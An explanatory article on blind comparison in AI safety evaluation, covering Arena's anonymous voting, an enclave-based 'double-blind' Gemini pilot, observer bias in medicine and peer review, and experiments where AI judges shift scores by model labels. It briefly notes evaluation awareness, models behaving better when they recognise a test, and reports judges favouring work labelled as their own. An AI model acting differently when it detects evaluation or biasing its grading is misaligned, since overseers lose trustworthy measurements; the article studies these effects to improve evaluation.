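# Blind model comparison in AI safety evaluation: why evaluators hide which model they are judging

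## What a blind comparison hides, and from whom

A blind comparison is a test in which the evaluator does not know which model produced which output. In AI safety work, the outputs are usually answers to requests that a model should refuse or handle with care, such as requests for help with a weapon or a cyberattack, and the evaluator judges how harmful each answer is. Evaluators hide the models' names because someone who has heard that one company is careful and another reckless may read the same answer differently depending on which company's name is on it.

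Suppose a user asks two models how to make a toxic gas at home. Both decline, one in a single sentence, but the other goes on to explain which household products people should never mix, and why. A grader who sees the models only as "Model K" and "Model R" scores each transcript for harm from 1 to 5, giving K's short refusal a 1 and R's longer one a 3. A colleague then scores the same transcripts with the real names shown. R's developer has a strong reputation for safety, so the colleague reads the passage on household products as responsible public information and gives it a 2. If the developer had a history of scandals, the colleague might have read the same passage as instructions with a disclaimer and given it a 4.

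The transcript is identical in all three readings. The *label effect* is the change in score caused by the name alone, calculated as the score with the name minus the score without it. Here it would be −1 for the flattering name and +1 for the damaging one. A single pair of scores can't establish this, because graders disagree anyway and one grader will often score the same transcript differently the second time. Researchers therefore have to assign labels at random across many transcripts and compare averages. The effect matters most for a ranking when it differs between models, because the order would stay the same if every name moved every score by the same amount. In the example only R's score moves, so its distance from K shrinks from two points to one or grows to three.

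An *evaluator* is any person or AI system that probes a model or scores its outputs, and a *grader* is an evaluator that only scores. An *AI judge* is a language model that scores or ranks the outputs of other models. Graders can rate each output on a scale or make a *pairwise comparison*, deciding which of two outputs to the same prompt is better or safer. An evaluation is *unblinded* if the evaluator knows the model's name and developer. A blind evaluation needs a *key holder*, a person or system that keeps the list linking code names to models until the scoring is over.

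Blind comparison comes from medicine. In 1784 a French royal commission that included Benjamin Franklin blindfolded people to test whether they could feel Franz Mesmer's "animal magnetism" without knowing whether anyone was applying it. In the British streptomycin trial of 1948, radiologists read tuberculosis patients' chest X-rays without knowing who had received the drug, much as a blind grader judges outputs without knowing which model produced them.

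### How an arena vote works

The best-known blind comparison of AI models is Chatbot Arena, a public website now called Arena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) traces it to LMSYS, a 2023 collaboration between researchers at Berkeley, Stanford and three other universities, and reports more than 3 million votes.

A visitor types in any prompt, and the platform picks two models and shows their answers side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation with both before voting for one of four options, which *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) lists as A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad. The site shows the models' names only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the platform then draws a new anonymous pair, even if the visitor stays in the same chat. Without a new pair, the visitor would know which models they were judging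 in the next round.

In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) ask each voter only which of two answers is better, rather than asking for marks out of ten. They explain that it is difficult to hold a large crowd of strangers to one grading rubric. By January 2024 they had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 people.

The votes become a ranking through a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives every AI model a single number for its strength. If A has strength *a* and B has strength *b*, then the probability that A wins a vote is

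1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a*)).

Two models of equal strength each have a 50% chance of winning a vote, and a model that leads by one unit has about a 73% chance. The software searches for the set of strengths that best fits all the recorded votes.

That formula cannot distinguish votes influenced by a model's name from votes based only on its answer. If voters could see the names, and a famous name doubled its model's odds against every rival, that model's fitted strength would be too high by the logarithm of 2, about 0.69. A million more votes would make the estimate more precise but leave the error in place, so the names have to be hidden until people have voted. Arena's public ranking excludes votes cast after the names appear, as well as all votes from its Side by Side mode, in which visitors choose two models by name. Arena keeps the Side by Side data for research, and in principle someone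 could compare the named votes with the anonymous ones to estimate the effect of the label. The estimate would be rough, because people who choose their own models do not choose at random.

Blind voting prevents people from judging a model by its reputation only while nothing in the conversation reveals which model it is. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* slightly overstates the benefit when it says that people cannot judge a model by its reputation because verdicts are blind. A visitor can ask a model "who made you?", so Chiang and colleagues discard conversations, along with their votes, if a keyword filter finds the name of a model, such as GPT or Claude, or of a company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. As they describe it, the filter would also discard an innocent conversation about OpenAI's finances, and it would not catch cases where a voter recognises a model by its phrasing.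 Any clue to a model's identity, whether in the output or in the test set-up, is an *identity leak*.

Other companies have copied the format. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Methodology* describes users choosing between two responses without knowing which model wrote each one.

Arena votes measure which answer people prefer, not which is safer, and a voter who asks for something dangerous may well prefer the model that supplies it. Few of the prompts are dangerous, either. When Chiang and colleagues ran OpenAI's moderation tool over them, it flagged 3% as unsafe. A safety evaluator can use the same procedure, in which a judge compares two anonymous outputs and learns the models' names only after giving a verdict, but has to ask which output is safer and choose the prompts deliberately.

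### Four arrangements that people call "blind"

People who test AI systems use the word "blind" for several arrangements that have little to do with one another:

- The grader does not know which model wrote the output. This guards against the label effect, and it is the only one of the four that makes a comparison blind in the sense defined above.
- The developer does not see the test questions. This guards against a model that has, in effect, studied the exam.
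- The public sees a code name where the model's real name would be. This protects a developer's plans for a product it has not released.
- The tested model has no sign that it is in a test. This guards against good behaviour that lasts only as long as the test does.

An evaluation can have any one of these without the rest.

Code names cause some confusion because blind graders see them too, but on Arena they serve a different purpose. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the platform adds an unreleased model under a unique anonymous label, collects votes until the rating settles (at least 1,000, typically more), sends the results privately to the developer, and removes the model. Visitors in an anonymous battle see no names before voting, so the label affects only what they learn afterwards. The developer knows throughout which model it is, and may test several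 variants this way before making any public.

Hiding a model's name from the grader does not prevent evaluation awareness, which is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. A model that recognizes a test may behave better in it, which makes the transcripts misleading even if they are graded fairly. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger Zvi reviewed Google's safety report on its new frontier model and found evaluation awareness "much higher", with mixed evidence on how much it affects the results. An evaluator could address this by building a scenario so realistic that no model would suspect a test, but the grader might still see the model's name on the transcript.

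### Google DeepMind's "double-blind" pilot

Hiding the questions from the developer is the easiest arrangement to mistake for blind comparison, because it was named "double-blind" in August 2026. On August 27, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that outside organisations had tested one of Google's proprietary Gemini models without either side revealing its secrets to the other.

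If a benchmark's questions get into a model's training data, the model's score can go up without the model being more capable. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on the pilot, cites earlier work that found strong evidence of such leakage in roughly half of 31 models. An evaluator who tests a model through the developer's interface has to send the questions in plain text. The alternative is for the developer to hand over the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behavior, but developers guard those closely. As far as Trask and colleagues know, no outside evaluator has ever received a frontier model's unencrypted weights just to keep a benchmark secret.

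Their way out is a secure enclave, a processor that encrypts everything in its memory with keys that the cloud provider cannot read. It works roughly like this:

1. One party starts the enclave. The chip signs a fingerprint of the software running on it, and both parties check that this is the software they expect.
2. The developer uploads the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator uploads the prompts and any code for the analysis.
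3. Each party reviews the other's code. Either may black out lines that contain trade secrets, as long as the enclave confirms that those lines call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
4. When both have approved, the enclave runs the test and releases the results to whichever party they agreed on.

In the pilot the model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, tested it on prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the consortium MLCommons. The prompts came from a reserve that no model had ever processed, and covered chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own private prompts on harmful content in Singapore's context. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind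 evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the responses. (OpenMined is the nonprofit that makes PySyft, the software that managed the exchange.)

Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the pilot fell short of the design in two ways, both of which matter for whether the questions stayed secret. Running Gemini on open-source components alone would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI accepted that some of Google's code would not be inspected. Google's own services also sign and verify the report on what the enclave is running, so the evaluators had to trust Google more than they would under the ideal design.

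AVERI's staff knew the outputs were Gemini's when they decrypted and judged them. The grading was not blind, and nobody meant it to be. The procedure starts with two organisations agreeing to test a particular model, and the signed fingerprint is meant to make an evaluator more certain of which model is running. Because the test included only one model, the graders would still have known which it was if AVERI had deleted the word "Gemini" from every file. If one of them had a high or low opinion of Google, encryption could not have stopped that opinion from affecting a borderline score. There is no sign that this happened, but it cannot be checked from the technical report, which gives no safety scores.

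Isaac and colleagues aptly compare the pilot to an exam whose questions the student must not see in advance. Many universities take the separate precaution of removing students' names before anyone marks the scripts. The pilot kept its test questions secret but did not hide from the evaluators which model they were judging.

The term "double-blind" can mislead here. In a medical trial it normally means that neither the patients nor the people who treat and assess them know who received which treatment. A reader familiar with that meaning will wrongly assume that AVERI's graders did not know whose answers they were scoring. The term is partly justified, because each of the two parties is blind to something, and Trask and colleagues say plainly that they mean mutual secrecy. Anyone who reads their abstract will not be misled, but far more people will see the headline, and a less confusing name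 was already available. More than a year earlier, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) had described the same two-way problem in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* and called it "mutual privacy", which does not imply anything about what the graders know.

An evaluation could have both protections. Several developers could load their models into one enclave, which would return the outputs under code names and reveal which model was which only after scoring. The design in *Double Blind Evals* doesn't seem to rule this out, since the parties already agree on what code runs and who receives the results. The difficulty would be getting rival companies to approve one another's code. Even with a single developer, Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review had replaced computing cost as the main bottleneck.

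## How knowing the model changes human judgement

### From a name to a verdict

A grader who sees a developer's name starts reading with an expectation. Suppose a model reports that it ran five checks on a piece of software, but the log contains only four. That could be deception or a mistake. Suppose a deceptive model would make this false report twice as often as an honest but careless model would. A grader who starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that this developer's model is deceptive should, by Bayes' rule, end up at about 18%. A grader who has heard bad things about the company and starts at 40% should end up at about 57%. If both have to judge whether the model was "probably deceptive", they will give opposite answers about the same log.

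Neither grader has reasoned badly. If the company's earlier models did deceive people more often, that is evidence about the new one. Some scientists defend showing reviewers the authors' names on similar grounds. The names may help a reviewer put the work in perspective, as Tomkins and Heavlin note in *Understanding Bias in Peer Review* (2017). But a safety evaluation is meant to find out whether the new model is safer than its rivals, and a score that already includes the developer's reputation will tend to confirm that reputation.

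Expectation also affects how hard people look for faults. An evaluator probing a model decides when to stop, and one who expects trouble will probably try more rewordings. If each attempt has a 5% chance of drawing out a harmful answer, ten attempts will find at least one about 40% of the time, and thirty attempts about 79% of the time. A failure recorded for the distrusted model might also have appeared in the trusted one after as many attempts. A grader working from fixed transcripts can't run more prompts, but can still search one model's answer closely for a dangerous step and skim the other's.

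The grader then has to interpret anything ambiguous, such as the passage on household products in the toxic gas example. The name may also change the pass mark. Two graders might agree that an answer rates 6 out of 10 for harm, yet one fails everything above 5 while the other passes this answer because they assume a careful developer meant well. All of these effects look the same in the data, so an experiment that compares named with anonymous outputs measures their combined effect.

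### Why safety grading is exposed

Knowing which model produced an answer can do little to change a grader's verdict when the grader has no discretion. If a test only measures whether a model's code passes a set of automated checks, the grader's opinion of the developer doesn't affect the result. Many safety verdicts do require discretion. A grader who calls an answer "deceptive" is making a claim about intent as well as truth. To decide whether a chemistry explanation is "harmful enough" to count, a grader has to weigh it against what any textbook contains. A detailed rubric reduces this discretion, but someone still has to apply it to borderline cases.

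The evaluator may also have a stake in the result. Developers' own staff test models before release, and when one company tests another's model, the graders work for a competitor. An outside evaluator may depend on the developer for the next round of access, much as AVERI needed Google's cooperation to test Gemini inside an enclave. An employee may want a favorable result and a competitor an unfavorable one, while an independent group may want to look tough or to be invited back. Even if nobody cheats, a slight bias is enough to decide a borderline case.

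Graders can't favour an employer's model if they don't know which one it is. But blinding also makes conflicts of interest harder to spot, which Tomkins and Heavlin list among the drawbacks of hiding authors' names from reviewers. In a safety evaluation, the key holder could catch most of these conflicts by checking the graders' employers against the list of models before handing out transcripts.

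### Doctors who knew the treatment

The best measurements of how knowing the treatment affects assessors' judgements come from medicine, where some randomised trials had the same patients assessed by two groups, only one of which knew who had received the new treatment. Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012), in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, pooled 21 such trials with 4,391 patients. Most of the outcomes required judgement, such as whether a wound had healed. For each group of assessors in each trial, they calculated an odds ratio, which is the odds of failure under the new treatment divided by the odds of failure in the comparison group. On average, the unblinded ratio was 0.64 times the blinded one (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96), so the unblinded assessors exaggerated the new treatment's effect on the odds of failure by 36%.

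Very few verdicts had to change to produce this bias. Imagine 100 treated and 100 untreated patients, with 20 failures in each group according to the blinded assessors. The odds ratio is 1, so the treatment has no effect. If the unblinded assessors record six of the treated failures as successes, the count becomes 14 against 20, the odds ratio drops to 0.65, and a useless treatment seems to cut the odds of failure by about a third. Those six are 3% of the 200 patients. Hróbjartsson and colleagues found that a median of 3% of patients would have to be reclassified to remove the bias from a real trial. In the trials with data on agreement, the blinded and unblinded assessors agreed on a median of 78% of patients.

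The same arithmetic applies to transcripts. Six lenient verdicts out of 200 would make one of two equally safe models look clearly safer, and this could happen even if named and anonymous grading agreed on most transcripts.

The unblinded assessors recorded 35% fewer failures than their blinded colleagues among patients on the new treatment, but only 18% fewer in the comparison group. In a trial that compared a pill with an intravenous version of the same antiviral drug, the bias probably went against the new treatment, and the discrepancy was extreme. Hróbjartsson and colleagues therefore advise against using 36% as a correction factor. Safety evaluators likewise couldn't correct unblinded scores by subtracting a standard amount for the effect of the label.

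They also tested whether assessors with a greater personal stake were more biased, scoring each unblinded assessor's involvement in the trial from 1 to 5 as a rough proxy for wanting the treatment to work. They found no significant association (P = 0.60). With 21 trials and such a rough proxy, this is weak evidence that stakes don't matter, but it is a reason not to assume that a conflict of interest must increase the bias.

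A 1-to-5 harm score resembles a medical rating scale more than a pass/fail verdict. *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2013) pooled 16 trials that used such scales and found that unblinded assessors exaggerated the treatment effect by 68%, with a wide confidence interval of 14% to 230%.

A later, much larger study, which Hróbjartsson co-wrote, found no evidence that blinding changed results on average. *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020), known as MetaBLIND, compared the results of blinded and unblinded trials within each of 142 meta-analyses, which contained 1,153 trials in total. For blinding of assessors of subjective outcomes, the ratio across 397 trials was 1.01 (95% credible interval 0.86 to 1.18), where 1 means no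 difference. For the most subjective outcomes it was 1.10, which is if anything in the opposite direction from the expected bias, though this estimate is very imprecise.

Both findings could be right because they come from different comparisons. The earlier reviews compared two assessments of the same patients, while Moustgaard and colleagues compared different trials, with different patients and designs. They suggest, for instance, that unblinded trials may also have looser entry rules and less control over whether patients stick to the treatment. This would make the treatment look weaker, which could offset some of the assessors' bias in its favour. Some "blinded" assessors may also have worked out which treatment patients received, and some trial reports describe their blinding so poorly that readers will misclassify them. Both errors push the ratio towards 1. However, Moustgaard and colleagues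 expect other flaws in unblinded trials to exaggerate the apparent effect of blinding more often than they hide it. Trials with two sets of assessors are also so rare that they may not be typical.

The two confidence ranges overlap between 0.86 and 0.96, so a modest average exaggeration is consistent with both. Particular trials can also have large biases even when the average bias is near zero.

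Other reviews also find clearer evidence of exaggeration within trials than between them. Page, Higgins and colleagues (2016), in *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, report a ratio of 1.01 when they pool four between-trial studies, but clear exaggeration in each of the three reviews that compared assessors within trials. *The impact of blinding on trial results* finds with low certainty that between-trial comparisons may show overestimated benefits, and gives moderate certainty to within-trial comparisons of yes/no outcomes. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* is the closest in subject to safety grading because it concerns harm. It too compares different trials, and its result is null, with a ratio of 1.00 across 858 trials and 1.01 for subjective outcomes.

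The within-trial evidence is the better guide for AI evaluation because it comes closest to measuring the effect of a label. It shows that knowing the label can change a verdict, but MetaBLIND is a good reason to doubt that it usually changes the verdict by as much as a third.

### Famous names in peer review

In scientific peer review, the authors' names are closer to a developer's brand. Review is called "single-blind" when reviewers can see these names and "double-blind" when they can't. In *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) randomly split the reviewers for a web search conference into two groups and showed the names to only one. Each of the 500 papers went to two reviewers from each group, though a few received only three reviews.

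Reviewers who saw the names were more favourable to papers with prestigious authors. The odds of a favourable review were 1.63 times as high for a paper with a famous author, 1.58 times as high for one from a top university, and 2.10 times as high for one from a top company (Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook). An odds multiplier of 2.10 would raise a paper's chance of a favourable review from 20% to 34%. The average score did not differ significantly between reviewers who saw the names and those who didn't, but seeing the names changed which papers reviewers favoured, and this kind of label effect can reorder a ranking.

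Those multipliers may not be pure label effects, for two reasons. First, reviewers bid for the papers they wanted, and those who could see names bid for fewer papers and favoured top institutions, so the two groups may have had different reasons for reviewing the same paper. Second, the calculation uses the blind reviewers' scores to measure a paper's quality, but the scores from two blind reviewers of the same paper correlated at only 0.38. If papers from top companies are better in ways that this noisy measure misses, the difference will appear as an effect of the name. *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review* (2019) examines how such measurement error, together with the way conferences assign papers, affects the test's false alarm rate.

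Okike and colleagues avoided both problems by using a single text, in an experiment that Tomkins and colleagues describe. They sent reviewers for an orthopaedics journal a fabricated manuscript, supposedly by two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons. Of the 119 reviewers who completed a review, those who saw the names were significantly more favourable than those who did not. But an older experiment by the economist Rebecca Blank, with 1,498 papers, found no significant advantage for authors at top institutions when reviewers knew who they were.

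Hiding names may also reduce agreement between reviewers. Information Matters' *Does double blind peer review reduce bias* (2022) reports that hiding authors' names had a weaker effect on prestige bias than one would hope, and that reviewers who couldn't see the names disagreed significantly more. Some of the lost agreement may have come from bias, because reviewers who all favour famous authors will agree with one another for that reason. *Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, a field experiment on 530 conference submissions, found that reviewers who saw names favoured submissions with more senior co-authors. The top-rated submissions under the two systems overlapped by only 40%, and the paper attributes part of the difference to noise.

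Safety graders will probably disagree with each other as peer reviewers do. Tomkins and colleagues calculate that using four blind reviewers per paper instead of two would raise their measure of reliability from 0.5 to 0.63, so an evaluator who hides the models' names still needs several graders per transcript.

### Text labelled "human" or "AI"

Experiments on AI text are more directly relevant. Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024), in *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, asked online workers to choose between human-written and AI-written texts that rephrased an encyclopedia paragraph, summarised a news article or argued for a position. Some workers saw no authorship labels, some saw true labels and some saw swapped labels. Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, used the same three conditions with 556 people. Participants compared passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises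 in Style*, a 1947 book that retells one trivial incident in 99 styles, with GPT-4's attempts at 30 of those styles, and chose the passage that better matched the style.

The table gives the percentage of human choices that went to the AI text.

| Task | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing (Zhu and colleagues) | 51.2 | 35.2 | 68.4 |
| Summaries (Zhu and colleagues) | 55.0 | 39.2 | 76.5 |
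| Persuasion (Zhu and colleagues) | 51.1 | 36.3 | 68.4 |
| Literary style (Haverals and Martin) | 55.3 | 47.8 | 61.5 |

When the rephrased paragraphs carried the label "Human Generated", the preference for them rose from 51.2% to 68.4%, which was 33 points higher than when they carried their true label. Workers could not tell the texts apart, as about half of them guessed wrong when asked which paragraph a person had written.

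That question weakens the design because Zhu and colleagues put it to workers in the unlabelled condition just before asking for a preference. Even those workers were therefore thinking about authorship, and their guesses and preferences were related. They may have marked down text they took for AI, or assumed that the better text must be human. Haverals and Martin kept every mention of AI away from their blind group, which makes their baseline more trustworthy. Their swing for people is smaller, at 13.7 points, while the 13 AI models that did the same task swung by 34.3 points. They also found an instance of the ambiguous-reading step, as labels could make the same feature of a passage count for it under one author and against it under the other.

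These experiments don't measure the effect of a developer's name. Zhu and colleagues used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, but the workers saw only "AI Generated", whichever model had written the text. Haverals and Martin labelled one passage as GPT-4's and the other as Queneau's, so the human results don't show whether people were reacting to GPT-4, to AI in general or to a celebrated author. In both experiments, people also judged which text was better, not whether either was harmful.

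An adequate experiment would have safety graders judge borderline transcripts labelled with developers' names, and would record who employs each grader. The effect could well be smaller than that of labelling text "human" or "AI", since every transcript would be attributed to an AI. It could also be larger for graders employed by one of the developers.

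## How a model's name changes an AI judge's score

### One output, two labels

Researchers can test AI judges for label effects more easily than they can test people. A peer reviewer who has scored a paper without knowing who wrote it can't forget it and score it afresh with the names attached, so most experiments on people have to compare different reviewers. An AI judge carries nothing over from one session to the next unless someone puts it in the prompt, so a researcher can give it the same transcript twice, change only the line that names the author, and attribute any consistent change in the score to that line.

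*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) gives a general definition of bias that fits this experiment. Let *s*(*x*) be the judge's score for an input *x*, and let *T* be a change to the input that leaves the facts and logic of the answer intact. An unbiased judge satisfies

E[*s*(*T*(*x*))] = E[*s*(*x*)],

where E is the average over repeated runs. Here *T* is the addition of a name. To estimate the label effect, the researcher averages the paired differences between the two scores over all the transcripts.

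Suppose an AI judge scores five transcripts from one model for harm, from 1 to 10.

| Transcript | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No name | 2 | 7 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 4.4 |
| Developer named | 2 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 3.8 |
| Difference | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −0.6 |

The name lowers the average harm score by 0.6. The transcripts' scores differ from one another by far more than that, but pairing removes those differences from the calculation, leaving a standard error of about 0.24. If the researcher had shown the named and unnamed versions as two unrelated batches, the standard error would have been about 1.3 and the effect would have been undetectable. Even with pairing, five transcripts are too few, since a difference this consistent would turn up by chance about 7% of the time.

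If the judge sees several answers at once, their order can change the scores too. *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), a method in which AI models grade one another's answers, separates the effects of names and order by repeating the grading in three ways: with names visible and the order shuffled, with names hidden and the order fixed, and with names hidden and the order shuffled. Comparing the two shuffled versions gives the effect of the names. Comparing the two nameless versions gives a less reliable estimate of the effect of position, because in a fixed order a high score for the first slot may come from the slot or from something distinctive about the answers in it. The paper therefore does not call this comparison a clean estimate of position bias.

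### "Your own" and "another language model"

A judge such as Claude might score an answer higher when the answer is labelled "Claude" because the name refers to itself, or because the internet is full of praise for Claude. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) separated these two explanations by using labels without model names. Each piece of work was labelled only as "your own selection" or as coming from "another language model".

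They also removed the models' own writing from the test, because a judge might recognise its own style. Ten models each made 30 sets of story ingredients, picking 20 for each set from a pool of 200 ready-made sentences that described events, characters, settings and styles. The same ten models scored the 300 sets from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence, "dimensionality" (whether the ingredients depend on one another) and "tellability" (whether the story would have a point).

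In the first experiment, which had no labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own sets a higher average score than other models' sets. The gap was 1.09 points for Kimi K2.6, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's sets highly, so most of that gap probably reflects the quality of its sets. After Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of each model's sets and the severity of each judge, the average advantage for a judge's own work was 0.18 points. That advantage fell to 0.003 points when they left out Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which had put at least 81% of their ratings on two adjacent scores.

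They slightly overstate their result when they conclude that self-preference, a judge's tendency to rate its own model's outputs higher than other judges do, disappears under these controls. When they kept all ten judges and allowed the effect to differ between them, the estimate was still 0.18 (95% confidence interval −0.08 to 0.44). The average effect could plausibly be zero or a modest preference, and the judges differed a lot. The sets also contained none of the models' own prose, where self-preference without labels usually appears.

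The second experiment added the labels. For each judge, Chae and colleagues found 40 pairs of sets that the judge had scored almost identically without labels. Each pair had one set from the judge itself and one from another model. The judge then scored each set separately, three times under each label, so half of the labels were false. The ten judges produced 4,800 evaluations in total.

The label changed the judge's scores, but who actually wrote the sets made almost no difference. Sets labelled as the judge's own averaged 4.92 if they really were its own and 4.91 if they weren't. Sets labelled as another model's averaged 4.50 and 4.48. Across the four scales, the "own" label raised scores by between 0.29 points (coherence) and 0.57 points (dimensionality). Individual dimensionality scores had a standard deviation of about 1.6, so the largest of these effects was roughly a third of a standard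 deviation.

The table shows how far each label moved each judge's average score from its unlabelled average. The last column is the difference between the two labels, calculated from the other two columns.

| Judge | Labelled "own" | Labelled "another model" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | +0.13 | −0.52 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +0.18 | −0.44 | 0.62 |
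| Kimi K2.6 | +0.15 | −0.39 | 0.53 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +0.08 | −0.27 | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.44 | +0.10 | 0.34 |
| Grok 4.3 | +0.13 | −0.20 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 | −0.34 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19 | −0.38 | 0.19 |

All ten judges preferred work labelled as their own, but the labels changed their scores in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised its scores for "own" work, while GPT-5.5 only lowered its scores for work from "another model". The last column is more reliable than the first two because it compares the same sets under two labels within one experiment. Whether a judge raised or lowered its scores is less certain, because that depends on the earlier unlabelled scores, which Chae and colleagues had also used to choose the pairs. If a set was chosen partly because its earlier score was high or low by chance, its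 next score would tend to move back toward its usual level regardless of the label.

Picking story ingredients is an odd task, so the researchers repeated the second experiment with 90 research proposals written by the same ten models. Another model rewrote the proposals to even out their style. On the same proposals, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 on a ten-point scale, novelty by 0.24 and excitement by 0.21. It lowered feasibility by 0.12 and had no clear effect on expected effectiveness.

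### Real names

When evaluators leave model names visible, the judge usually sees a real name, such as "Claude" or "Gemini", and may associate it with much more than ownership. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each write a short blog post for each of ten titles. The three models then judged all 30 posts with no names, with the true names, and with two arrangements of false names. They voted for the best post on each title and rated every post for coherence, informativeness and conciseness.

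Gemini chose its own posts 45% of the time when no names were shown, 11% when the true names were shown, and 51% when its posts were labeled "Claude". Claude chose its own posts 47% of the time without names, 60% under its own name, and 18% when they were labeled "Gemini". Across the experiment, false names moved vote shares by up to 50 percentage points and detailed ratings by up to 12 percentage points.

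The votes exaggerate the effect because they record only the winner. If two posts are nearly equal, a small bias can turn a narrow loss into a win on many titles. Every false arrangement also renamed all three posts at once, so when Claude's post lost votes as "Gemini", part of the loss may have come from a rival that was now called "Claude". Saraf and colleagues used only ten titles and report no significance tests. The large swings are still convincing evidence that names matter to these judges, but the exact percentages are unreliable.

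Ownership still doesn't easily explain Gemini's reaction to its own name. In the experiment by Chae and colleagues, a later Gemini model added 0.30 points to work for being its "own". The two experiments used different model versions and tasks, but the contrast fits the idea that the name "Gemini" had a poor reputation that outweighed any bonus for the judge's own work.

A small code-review experiment from September 2026 suggests a similar effect on decisions, rather than on scores as with the blog posts. Three open-weight models reviewed short pieces of Python code, some with a planted bug. Each piece had a tag naming the AI model that had supposedly submitted it, and the same code appeared under different tags. The reviewer had to either merge the code or test it first. Testing took three minutes, while merging a bug lost two hours.

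With Google's Gemma named as the author, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b switched from merging to testing in 34 of 126 decisions. It was most lenient towards OpenAI names, whereas Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B was least lenient towards its own family and most lenient towards Anthropic's models. Each reviewer ranked the names in a fairly stable order, but no two reviewers' rankings showed a clear positive correlation, so it is unlikely that they had all learned one public ranking of AI models from their training data. The study's author checked only 10 of the 63 code pairs by hand (an AI agent screened the rest) and switched off the reviewers' step-by-step reasoning, which might have changed the results.

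Hiding model names can reduce a judge's bias in scoring its own work without eliminating it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior*, asked five models to explain which kinds of merchant pose a high risk to a payment network, then to score their own and one another's explanations with and without names. They measured each judge's self-bias as its score for its own explanation minus the average score from the other four judges. Hiding the names reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's self-bias from +0.77 to +0.56 and Grok 4's from +0.71 to +0.60. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored itself lower than the other judges did, and its self-bias shrank from −0.31 to −0.16. The average reduction was 25.8%, and no judge's bias changed sign.

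On these figures, the names account for about a quarter of the bias. This estimate is rough because each model contributed only one set of explanations. Scoring each set ten times shows how consistent a judge is, but not whether the result would hold for other explanations. GPT-5.1's change, from −0.33 to −0.30, is too small to mean anything. Wang and colleagues also replaced the names with "Expert 1" to "Expert 5", and "expert" is itself a flattering label.

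### Topic and language

In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models (o3-mini, Deepseek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) write 4,800 statements on 24 contested topics, from lockdowns to the war in Ukraine. Each model then rated how much it agreed with every statement under ten source conditions: no source, an unspecified AI model, each of the four named models, "a person", and a person from France, China or the USA. This produced 192,000 ratings.

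When no source was given, average agreement was above 90% for every combination of judge and author. Germani and Spitale write that this alignment "breaks down" once a source appears, which fits some nationality labels but not the model names. When they told a judge that an AI model had written a statement, agreement generally stayed high. The label "a person from China" had a much larger effect, lowering Deepseek Reasoner's agreement by 6.2% across all topics and by 24.4% on international politics. On international politics, it lowered Grok 2's agreement by 14.2% and o3-mini's by only 2.6%. Mistral's drop of 4.5% was not statistically significant.

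In the paper's most dramatic example, Deepseek Reasoner gave a statement supporting Taiwan's independence 85% agreement when the author was labelled "a person" and 0% when the author was labelled "a person from China". This case was hand-picked, so the averages are a better guide to the usual size of the effect. On the war in Gaza, the same "person from China" label raised Deepseek Reasoner's agreement by 1.2%.

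Three of the four judges in the experiment also agreed less with statements when told they had written them, and only o3-mini agreed slightly more, so judges don't always favour work labelled as their own. Yet on the origin of COVID-19, Mistral agreed more with statements it had supposedly written (98.3%) than with ones attributed to the other models (about 95%). The overall pattern is the reverse of the one in Chae and colleagues' experiment, possibly because agreeing with a political claim is different from rating its quality.

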